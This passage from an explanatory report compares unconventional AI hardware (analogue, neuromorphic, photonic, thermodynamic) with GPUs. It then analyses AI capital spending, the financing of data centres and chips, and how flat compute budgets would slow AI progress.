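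The job was also far too small to keep an H100 busy. The new circuit would use 6.1 nanojoules per token for each of twelve attention heads, which work in parallel, so a 70,000-fold advantage implies that the H100 used about 5 millijoules per token for all twelve. But the cache in this test holds only about 3 megabytes at 16-bit precision, and an H100 reading at full speed and drawing its full 700 watts would need about 0.7 millijoules to read it. Compared with a GPU used this well, the circuit would use about 9,000 times less energy, or about 2,200 times less if the GPU stored its cache at 4 bits (the analogue circuit stores 3). That would still be a very large saving, if a real chip can achieve it.

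Attention is only part of a language model's work, though. If a share *f* of the energy goes to one step, and new hardware makes that step *s* times as efficient, the overall saving is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If attention takes 30 per cent of the energy, making it 70,000 times more energy-efficient reduces the total by a factor of only 1.43, and a 2,200-fold improvement does almost as well. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that a large overall saving would require better hardware for the other layers too.

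The simulated models were small and a little worse than the originals. A version of GPT-2 with the analogue attention averaged 41.8 per cent on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0 for the public model. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were 51.7 and 55.1. The team also trained an ordinary GPT-2 XL, which scored 50.2, so the shortfall may come from less training rather than from the circuit.

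### Training on inexact hardware

Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier for an analogue chip than training one. Ulmann and colleagues recommend focusing on inference, partly because it can account for more than 90 per cent of the energy and cost of AI at scale. That figure doesn't fit Anthropic, which used at least two-thirds of its compute in early 2026 for training, research and internal work.

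Training usually relies on backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. On an analogue chip, this requires extra circuits, whose imperfections make the calculation inaccurate. The chip can do part of the work digitally, but then it needs analogue-digital converters between each layer and the next.

One alternative is equilibrium propagation, which treats the network as a circuit that settles into a state of minimum energy. The chip first lets the circuit settle for a given input, then nudges the outputs towards the right answer and lets it settle again. The change in voltage across each resistor determines how to adjust that resistor, so the chip doesn't have to send an error signal back through the network. Because the circuit's imperfections affect both runs, the adjustment accounts for them.

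Most work on running language models on analogue chips adapts models already trained on digital ones. Earlier studies used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) tested models up to Llama-3-8B under simulated noise. Their method keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones to compensate for the hardware's errors. This costs much less than retraining the whole model, but the original model still has to be trained on digital chips.

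### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2022 that engineers might accept these imperfections instead of trying to eliminate them. Each machine would learn parameters that suit its own circuits, so the hardware could be cheap, imprecise and very low in power. Hinton called this mortal computation because what a machine had learned would be lost when it broke, whereas a digital model's parameters work identically on any suitable chip and survive the loss of one.

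The drawback is that nobody can copy what one machine has learned onto the others. A company could distil an older machine into each new one, but that takes compute every time. If each distillation cost a thousandth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek's V3 cost to train, 10,000 machines would cost $56 million, ten times as much as V3's training run.

Exact copies also speed up training. Today thousands of chips hold the same parameters, learn from different pieces of text, and combine the changes they calculate. Mortal machines couldn't do this, because a useful change to one machine's parameters might be harmful in another. By 2023 Hinton had come to think that sharing knowledge this way might make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence, even though it uses a lot of power.

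Mortal computation makes most sense for a device that works alone for a long time, such as a sensor or a household robot, and much less sense for a company with 100 million users. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) instead proposes building a finished model permanently into analogue hardware, giving up the ability to reprogram most or all of it. Such a chip would still need to reproduce the model's parameters accurately, and a better model could make it obsolete within months.

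### Chips that work only when something happens

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's signalling. An artificial neuron in such a chip adds up the signals it receives, sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, when the total passes a threshold, and then resets. For example, if the threshold is 1 and a neuron receives signals of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, it spikes after the third, when the total reaches 1.2.

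A neuromorphic chip is event-driven, meaning it computes only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, a conventional chip does a million multiplications to update them. If only 2 per cent of the neurons spike, a neuromorphic chip does 20,000 additions. The saving is large for tasks such as processing video of an empty corridor, where little changes, but it disappears if most neurons are active all the time.

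Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is one of the largest such machines. It combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel claimed it could do 20 quadrillion operations a second on conventional neural networks, at over 15 trillion operations per joule. That efficiency would be about five times the H100's peak at 8-bit precision.

The baseline is misleading, however. Intel fed random noise to a network with nine-tenths of its connections removed and only a tenth of its neurons active at a time. It also said the machine can process about 380 trillion signals between neurons per second, a fiftieth of the headline 20 quadrillion operations. The machine must therefore have skipped most of those operations. Skipping useless work is an advantage, but the figure is a poor guide to performance on a network that needs all its connections.

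SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, takes the more flexible approach of simulating neurons in software, on many small processor cores that exchange short messages. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) list an announced SpiNNaker2 system with 5.2 billion neurons and expect systems with more than 10 billion by 2026. However, neuron count is a poor measure of what a machine can do.

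Kudithipudi and colleagues see software as a major obstacle. A programmer can move an ordinary neural network from one make of chip to another fairly easily, but often has to rewrite a spiking one. The field also lacks agreed benchmarks and has no mathematical proof that its machines are faster at any important problem. Many users won't switch unless they see a clear advantage.

The results for language models are modest so far. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small GPU for portable devices, and used half the energy. They did not compare it with a data-centre GPU.

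### Memory beside the arithmetic, without spikes

IBM's NorthPole also takes ideas from the brain but is an ordinary digital chip in most respects. It has no spiking neurons, so Kudithipudi and colleagues leave it out of their count. Each of its 256 cores has its own memory beside its arithmetic units, and the chip has no external memory for parameters.

In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. Together they produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or about 42 tokens per joule. IBM reported that this was 72.7 times as efficient as the GPU with the fastest response time. But a GPU responds fastest when it serves few users, and it then uses the most energy per token. An H100 serving about 300 users could in theory produce over 200 tokens per joule with a model of this size, ignoring the KV cache and all other losses.

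NorthPole's main strength is speed for each user, since every token took less than a millisecond, but each chip can store very little. IBM later built a rack of 288 cards that runs three copies of a model with 8 billion parameters. Each copy therefore needs 96 cards, whereas a single H100 can hold the whole model.

### Computing with light

A photonic chip encodes numbers in the brightness or phase of light. It multiplies by passing light through a component that transmits a chosen fraction, so light of strength 6 becomes 3 if half gets through. A detector adds several beams by measuring their combined strength. These operations can be very fast and produce little heat, but the chip still needs lasers, electronic memory, and converters at its input and output. Optical components are also far larger than transistors.

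In April 2025, Lightmatter and Lightelligence each described a photonic processor in *Nature*. Earlier photonic processors had managed only simple demonstrations, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues report that Lightmatter's processor ran versions of the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. Its accuracy was close to that of electronic chips on many of these tasks.

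The two photonic designs don't match the best electronic chips in raw performance, although *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) reports that they match electronic chips. Lightmatter's processor did 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scale. That is a fifteenth of the H100's peak. It used 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, so it did about 60 per cent as many operations per joule as an H100 at its peak. This is good for an early device, but the processor doesn't yet save energy.

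In *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter presents its photonic processor as a look ahead and says that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. It sells optical links for that purpose and, according to its company history, *Building What Comes Next*, had raised $850 million by 2024. Better links could raise the utilisation of ordinary accelerators, so optical hardware may reduce the cost of AI even if the arithmetic is still done electronically.

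*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that avoids some of the conversions. It sends signals round a loop of optics and analogue electronics until they settle on an answer, and converts only the final result to digital form. The machine they built has only 256 weights, but the researchers estimate that a full-sized version could be over 100 times as efficient as a GPU.

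### Putting noise to work

Ordinary chips use enough energy to keep random heat from disturbing their results. Thermodynamic chips use the randomness instead. This could suit image generators and other programs that need random numbers anyway. The American start-up Extropic builds circuits that act as weighted coins, each giving +1 or −1 with a probability that depends on its neighbours:

$$P(x_i = +1) = \sigma\Big(2\beta\big(\textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j + h_i\big)\Big)$$

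*J<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the connection between coins *i* and *j*, *h<sub>i</sub>* is coin *i*'s own bias, β sets how strongly these matter, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The coin is fair when the expression inside σ is 0, and gives +1 about 88 per cent of the time when it is 2. Training adjusts the connections until the network, after many flips, tends to settle into patterns that resemble the training data.

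A single network of this kind gets stuck because, once it has settled on a picture of a shoe, it can reach a picture of a coat only through a long series of unlikely patterns. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) therefore chain two to eight networks together. The first starts from pure noise, and each network removes some of the noise, so none has to make a large jump.

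They conclude that such a chip could match a GPU's picture quality with about 10,000 times less energy. The comparison uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny images of clothes, reduced to pure black and white. The team built and measured only the circuit that produces random bits, whose output stops depending on its previous state after about 100 nanoseconds. It simulated the rest of the chip on GPUs and estimated its energy use from a physical model, so the 10,000-fold saving is a projection for a chip that had not been built.

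On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the estimated energy saving was only about tenfold. For this test, Jelinčič and colleagues combined the thermodynamic model with a conventional neural network, which could be a tenth of its usual size. The conventional network still used nearly all the energy, so making the thermodynamic part more efficient would hardly reduce the total.

Extropic has since announced a chip called Z1 and adapted transformers to it. *Z1T* (2026) estimates an energy saving of over 100-fold compared with an H100. Z1 connects each coin to only 16 others, and the models built for it give each output just four inputs, while an output in an ordinary transformer layer might have thousands. A second, digital chip does the calculations that Z1 can't. Extropic found that its sparse models improve predictably with scale, which is encouraging, but the energy figures are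 still estimates.

A competitor, Normal Computing, has built a proof-of-principle machine. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes how it drew random samples and solved small problems in linear algebra. The company finished designing a chip in August 2025. Neither company has shown that its hardware can train a large language model.

### Reversible and quantum computers

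Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A reversible computer avoids this minimum because it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. But an H100 uses about 250 million times that minimum for each 16-bit operation, so the limit has almost no effect on training costs today.

Reversible circuits can also recover some of the energy that ordinary circuits waste in charging wires, if they run slowly. Halving the speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation but requires twice as many chips to do the same work. For a $30,000 chip that uses $3,000 of electricity in its lifetime, that would save $1,500 of electricity and add $30,000 in hardware costs. The chips would have to be far cheaper for this to save money.

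Quantum computers use states that can be combinations of 0 and 1, and in theory they can solve certain problems, such as finding the factors of large numbers, much faster than ordinary computers. Training a language model is mostly simple arithmetic on an enormous amount of text, and nobody has found a comparable speedup for it. A quantum computer would still have to take in all that text, and today's machines are too small and error-prone. Quantum computers might produce useful scientific data on molecules, but that wouldn't make it cheaper to train a model on the data.

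### What investors are paying for

Unconventional AI raised $475 million within about two months of its founding in September 2025, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Rao had already sold an AI chip company to Intel and a model-training company to Databricks. He argues that natural learning systems use the physics of the material they are made of, rather than simulating learning with numbers. His company compares its plan to testing a racing car in a wind tunnel instead of calculating the airflow.

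In June 2026 Unconventional AI presented Un-0, a series of models based on oscillators (Deutscher, 2026, *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*). Oscillators are circuits that swing back and forth and can influence one another's rhythm. In October the company bought the Israeli chip company NeuReality for an estimated $150 million to $200 million. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality* describes Unconventional AI's technology as 1,000 times more energy efficient than Nvidia's, but Rao said only that the company was "chasing" that improvement. Globes adds that nobody has yet used these analogue circuits commercially.

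The two thermodynamic start-ups have announced smaller sums. Normal Computing (2026) reports more than $85 million in total funding. Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the American government for up to $75 million, but the government hasn't yet awarded the grant. All these sums are small next to what the laboratories spend on existing chips. Unconventional AI's first $475 million would have paid for less than five days of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026.

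### How far from the frontier?

No frontier model has been trained or served on any of this hardware. These are the largest examples of each kind discussed here:

| Hardware | Built and run | Simulated or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue in-memory | Speech recogniser, 45 million weights | Llama-3-8B, 8 billion |
| Neuromorphic | Language model adapted to Loihi 2, 370 million (preliminary) | – |
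| NorthPole (digital) | Language model, 8 billion | – |
| Photonic | Versions of ResNet and BERT, at most 340 million | – |
| Thermodynamic | Small problems in linear algebra | Generator of tiny images; Z1T |

*Physical Foundation Models* estimates that a current frontier model has about a trillion parameters, 125 times as many as the largest model in the table. The table also makes the new hardware look more capable than it is, because nearly all these language models were trained on conventional chips.

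A sudden advance is still possible despite the gap. Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for an "AlexNet moment" and point out that AlexNet needed only two GPUs, so a small machine might be enough to prove the idea. But those GPUs were already cheap, widely available and easy enough to program, and AlexNet clearly beat its rivals on a test that researchers cared about. None of the new machines has yet had a comparable win with a language model.

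## What would happen to progress if spending stopped growing?

None of this new hardware is ready to replace today's accelerators, so for the next few years developers will get more compute mainly by buying or renting more of the usual chips. This has become expensive even for the richest companies, and investors have begun to doubt that spending can keep rising as it has.

### How much the industry is spending

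Estimates of total spending differ mostly because they cover different companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft say they will spend. The credit-rating agency Moody's also counts Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave (Key4biz, *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, 2026). The research firm TrendForce leaves out CoreWeave but includes four Chinese companies (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). The widest estimate, from the research firm Gartner, covers all buyers of AI infrastructure worldwide (Business Standard, *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*).

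| Estimate | Who it covers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion |
| Moody's | Those four, Oracle, CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| TrendForce | Those four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Gartner | All buyers of AI infrastructure | $1.56 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

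The first three totals include some spending that isn't for AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business.

In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that capital spending on AI chips and data centres would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is almost 1 per cent of world GDP, or 3 per cent of American GDP.

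Past spending forecasts have been far too low. Since analysts first estimated the 2027 spending of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, they have raised their figures by an average of 183 per cent, according to a Barron's analysis in Mint (2026). The average revision over the past decade was 33 per cent.

### Who pays?

Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for all this with cash from their operations. In the first nine months of 2026, the same five companies generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow and spent $556.9 billion on capex, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. In their latest quarter they spent $31.8 billion more than they generated, and only Microsoft covered its own spending (PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending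 as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026)). Goldman Sachs expects capex at the large cloud companies to exceed operating cash flow every year from 2026 to 2028, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿资本开支压力将延续至2028年* (2026).

Shareholders and lenders make up the difference. The five companies cut share buybacks by 83 per cent and now put that money into data centres. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Moody's put the five companies' debt in mid-2026 at about $770 billion. They had a further $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly don't count as debt, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

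All these investors are relying on customers to pay eventually. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the worries are overblown because revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI shows that people will pay for AI. But that revenue has to keep growing for years to cover leases that haven't started yet.

### A loan for a gigawatt of chips

In the $34.5 billion deal for Anthropic's TPUs, a special-purpose company borrows the money to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic, which could not afford to buy the chips itself. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the value of the equipment they could claim in a default.

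If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange to sell the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then makes up any remaining shortfall on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Epoch AI describes three groups of lenders, known as tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
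| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75 per cent | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5 per cent | No | Last |

If the A2 lenders had charged 8.5 per cent, as the B lenders did, the interest on their $24 billion would have been $660 million a year higher. Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most that much to them, because part of the lower rate reflects their being repaid first. The B lenders took the risk of lending to Anthropic with only the racks as security.

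Anthropic also needs data centres to house the chips. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build them at five sites. They will lease the data centres to Fluidstack, and Anthropic will pay Fluidstack for the space. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

The loans total nearly $50 billion, for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI therefore concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Broadcom and the two main investors, Apollo and Blackstone, hope to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by the end of 2028. That would require roughly $700 billion at the price of the first deal.

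However, Broadcom earns money when Anthropic uses more TPUs, so a fall in demand for AI could reduce Broadcom's sales at the same time as the guarantees required it to pay Anthropic's lenders.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. Google's relationship with Anthropic is a good example of circular financing. Google has invested in Anthropic, Anthropic rents Google's chips, and Google guarantees part of the rent on the buildings. If Anthropic got into trouble, Google could lose money on all three arrangements.

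The Bank of England estimates that the big cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It puts their total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion, and expects AI companies to need more financing in 2027. Some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have become choosier about which data centres they finance (Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*).

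The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had already dropped about 20 per cent between early October and its lowest point in November. On November 25 it was still 17 per cent below its peak, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). Doubts about AI spending contributed, but so did inflation and new American tariffs. The worst day for some chip companies was November 5, when Nvidia lost 9 per cent and AMD 17 per cent. Democrats had just made large gains in the American elections, and investors feared tougher scrutiny of AI and delays to data centres (The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026)).

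Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). At the lower valuation, selling the same stake in the company would raise about a quarter less for chips.

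Even so, financing was still available at the end of November. SpaceX borrowed $32 billion for chips in the week before the Bank's report, and in October the big cloud companies were planning to spend more in 2027. But 52 per cent of fund managers in a November survey by Bank of America expected at least one of those companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Epoch AI's conclusion about financing seems right for now, though it looks less secure than it did in August.

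### Power, memory and building delays

Money is only one possible limit. In 2024, when spending was far below its present level, researchers at Epoch AI studied whether factors including electricity, chip production and training data would stop training runs from growing until 2030. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 400 times as large as the $0.8 billion run priced earlier, so it would cost about $320 billion at today's prices.

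Two of those limits have since begun to take effect. The first is electricity. A connection to the grid can take years in northern Virginia, and up to ten years in some parts of Europe, according to Moody's. The developers of several American projects therefore plan to generate their own power. Moody's also expects construction in America to be slower and more expensive than planned. Microsoft has already lowered its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

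Chips are also in short supply, especially memory chips. Manufacturers have already sold nearly all the memory for AI systems they will make in 2027 and 2028. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81 per cent in 2027, but some of that increase will come from higher memory prices rather than more computing.

Training data has been less of an obstacle so far, partly because of the shift towards reinforcement learning.

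These shortages mean that compute could grow more slowly even if spending keeps growing at the same pace. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. For a company that rents, this increase cancels out about a year's normal improvement in chips.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The leading laboratories could keep increasing their compute for a while even if the world's supply of chips grew more slowly, because they don't yet use most of that supply. Epoch AI measures their compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI.

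The five laboratories' total is about 6.1 million chips, or 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimated were running worldwide. If new chips take six months to install rather than three, only about 12 million were running, and the laboratories' share was about half. Companies used much of the rest to choose the posts and advertisements people see online, or to serve smaller AI companies and other cloud customers.

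OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If all five laboratories kept quadrupling theirs each year and the world's supply kept tripling, they would need every AI chip in the world by about the spring of 2029. Epoch AI calculates that if only OpenAI and Anthropic grew that fast, starting with a combined 20 per cent of the world's supply, they would use about 80 per cent within five years.

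After that, the laboratories' compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To quadruple the world's supply every year when a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, buyers would have to increase their spending by a factor of

$$\frac{4}{1.3} \approx 3.1$$

If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, nearly as much as the American economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI says only that spending would have to more than double each year, but even doubling would take it to $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

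Current forecasts are far below that rate. TrendForce expects the nine companies' spending to grow by 60 per cent in 2027, and Moody's and Goldman Sachs expect slower growth for smaller groups of companies. If spending grew by 60 per cent, the computing power bought each year would roughly double. The laboratories' fourfold growth is therefore likely to end within a few years, even if spending keeps rising.

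### What flat spending would mean

If the world spent the same amount on chips every year, the number of chips in use would still rise for several years, because each year's purchases would add to those already running. Suppose that the computing power bought each year has been growing 2.7-fold, as it did in 2025, and that spending then levels off. Chips improve 1.3-fold a year and last five years. Counting the purchases of the last year of growth as 1:

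| Years of flat spending | Computing power bought that year | Total in use | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | – |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 3.7 | 11.8 | 1.3 times |

After five years, the world would have over seven times as much computing power as when spending levelled off. If computing power had instead grown 4-fold a year, the world would have about 1,000 times as much.

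If a laboratory rents its chips, a freeze in its own budget would slow the growth of its computation sooner. Its yearly bill covers all the chips it uses, not just the new ones, so a flat bill buys only 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before, starting with the first year of the freeze.

What this does to progress depends on how fast methods improve. If compute grows 4-fold a year and methods make it go 3 times as far, effective compute grows 12-fold. With a flat bill, it grows 1.3 × 3, or about 4-fold. If methods also slow down, to an improvement of 1.5 times a year, it grows only about 2-fold:

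| Yearly compute bill | Growth in compute | Improvement in methods | Growth in effective compute | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.1-fold | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 250,000 times |
| Grows 60 per cent | 2.1 times | 3 times | 6.2 times | 9,500 times |
| Flat | 1.3 times | 3 times | 3.9 times | 900 times |
| Flat | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.95 times | 28 times |

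A 900-fold gain is still large, but it would take only 2.7 years at the present rate. If spending stayed flat, progress that now takes a year would take about 1.8 years, or 3.7 years if methods also improved more slowly. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, five years at the present rate would cut the reducible error to about 11 per cent of its starting level. Over the same period, flat spending would leave 30 per cent of the starting level, or 55 per cent with the slower improvement in methods.

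The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect some slowdown. Some of the most valuable past improvements gave larger savings as models grew, and researchers would run fewer large experiments than if their budgets kept rising. But if final training runs grew more slowly, the cost of an experiment close to the frontier would also rise more slowly. AI systems may also take over enough of the research to speed up the search for methods, and then even 3 times could be too low.

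### A forecast of longer tasks

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to predict more formally how slower growth in compute would affect progress. They used METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

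Their model assumes that the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E*:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

β describes how much harder new ideas get to find as methods improve, and λ how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. Slower growth in compute therefore hurts twice, because training runs grow more slowly and so do the improvements in methods. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, the result is simple:

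$$\text{growth rate of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth rate of compute}$$

γ measures how much the time horizon rises with training compute when methods stay the same. To check that it is roughly constant, the team compared models of different sizes in Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They estimated γ at 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The relationship held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains may have begun to level off at the largest amounts.

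Whitfill and colleagues then used a press report of OpenAI's spending plans, in which the growth of its compute slows around 2028. In their forecast, AI can succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend predicts. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. When the team allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

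OpenAI still planned to spend more every year, so flat spending would slow progress much more. Compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate in the team's data. If that relationship held and compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every 2.6 years instead of every seven months. This is even slower than the last row of the table above, because in the model, methods would improve less than 1.5-fold a year.

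The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that compute caused the trend. Any two things that grow at steady rates will be proportional to each other, so the history alone can't show that one drives the other. The comparison of model sizes supports the link from training compute to longer tasks, but not the link from experiments to better methods. The team assumed that compute, rather than people or AI systems, limits research. Including human researchers makes little difference, because halving the growth of compute would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent. But the model rules out the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more compute.

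METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it ruled out training compute as the reason. This fits the model poorly, but doesn't refute it, because the model also counts compute for experiments and Anthropic's research budget was growing very fast. The forecast is best taken as what would happen if ideas depend on large experiments.

### Who would slow down most?

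A company with a flat budget would have to take chips from research to meet growing demand from customers. Suppose a laboratory uses a third of its chips to serve customers and two-thirds for research. If use of its models doubled and each request still took as much computation, customers would need two-thirds of the chips, leaving one-third for research. Cheaper inference would leave more chips for research. Meta, for example, expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But customers would use up some of that saving if they gave AI longer tasks.

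If spending stopped growing only at the leading companies, followers could catch up. A company with a tenth of a leader's compute would have as much as the leader in about two years if its compute kept growing 4-fold a year while the leader's grew 1.3-fold. A general shortage of money would probably hurt followers too, and they would have fewer new methods and models to copy. The cost of matching today's models would still keep falling, since much of the decline comes from better methods and cheaper chips.

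If spending fell sharply, the chips and buildings would still exist, and anyone with money left might rent them cheaply. The financial historian John Turner, writing in Mint, calls this a "useful bubble". Investors in nineteenth-century railways and 1990s internet companies often lost money, but they paid for infrastructure that other people went on using. However, AI servers last only a few years, while railway lines last for decades, so a laboratory would have much less time to use the servers left over from an AI crash.
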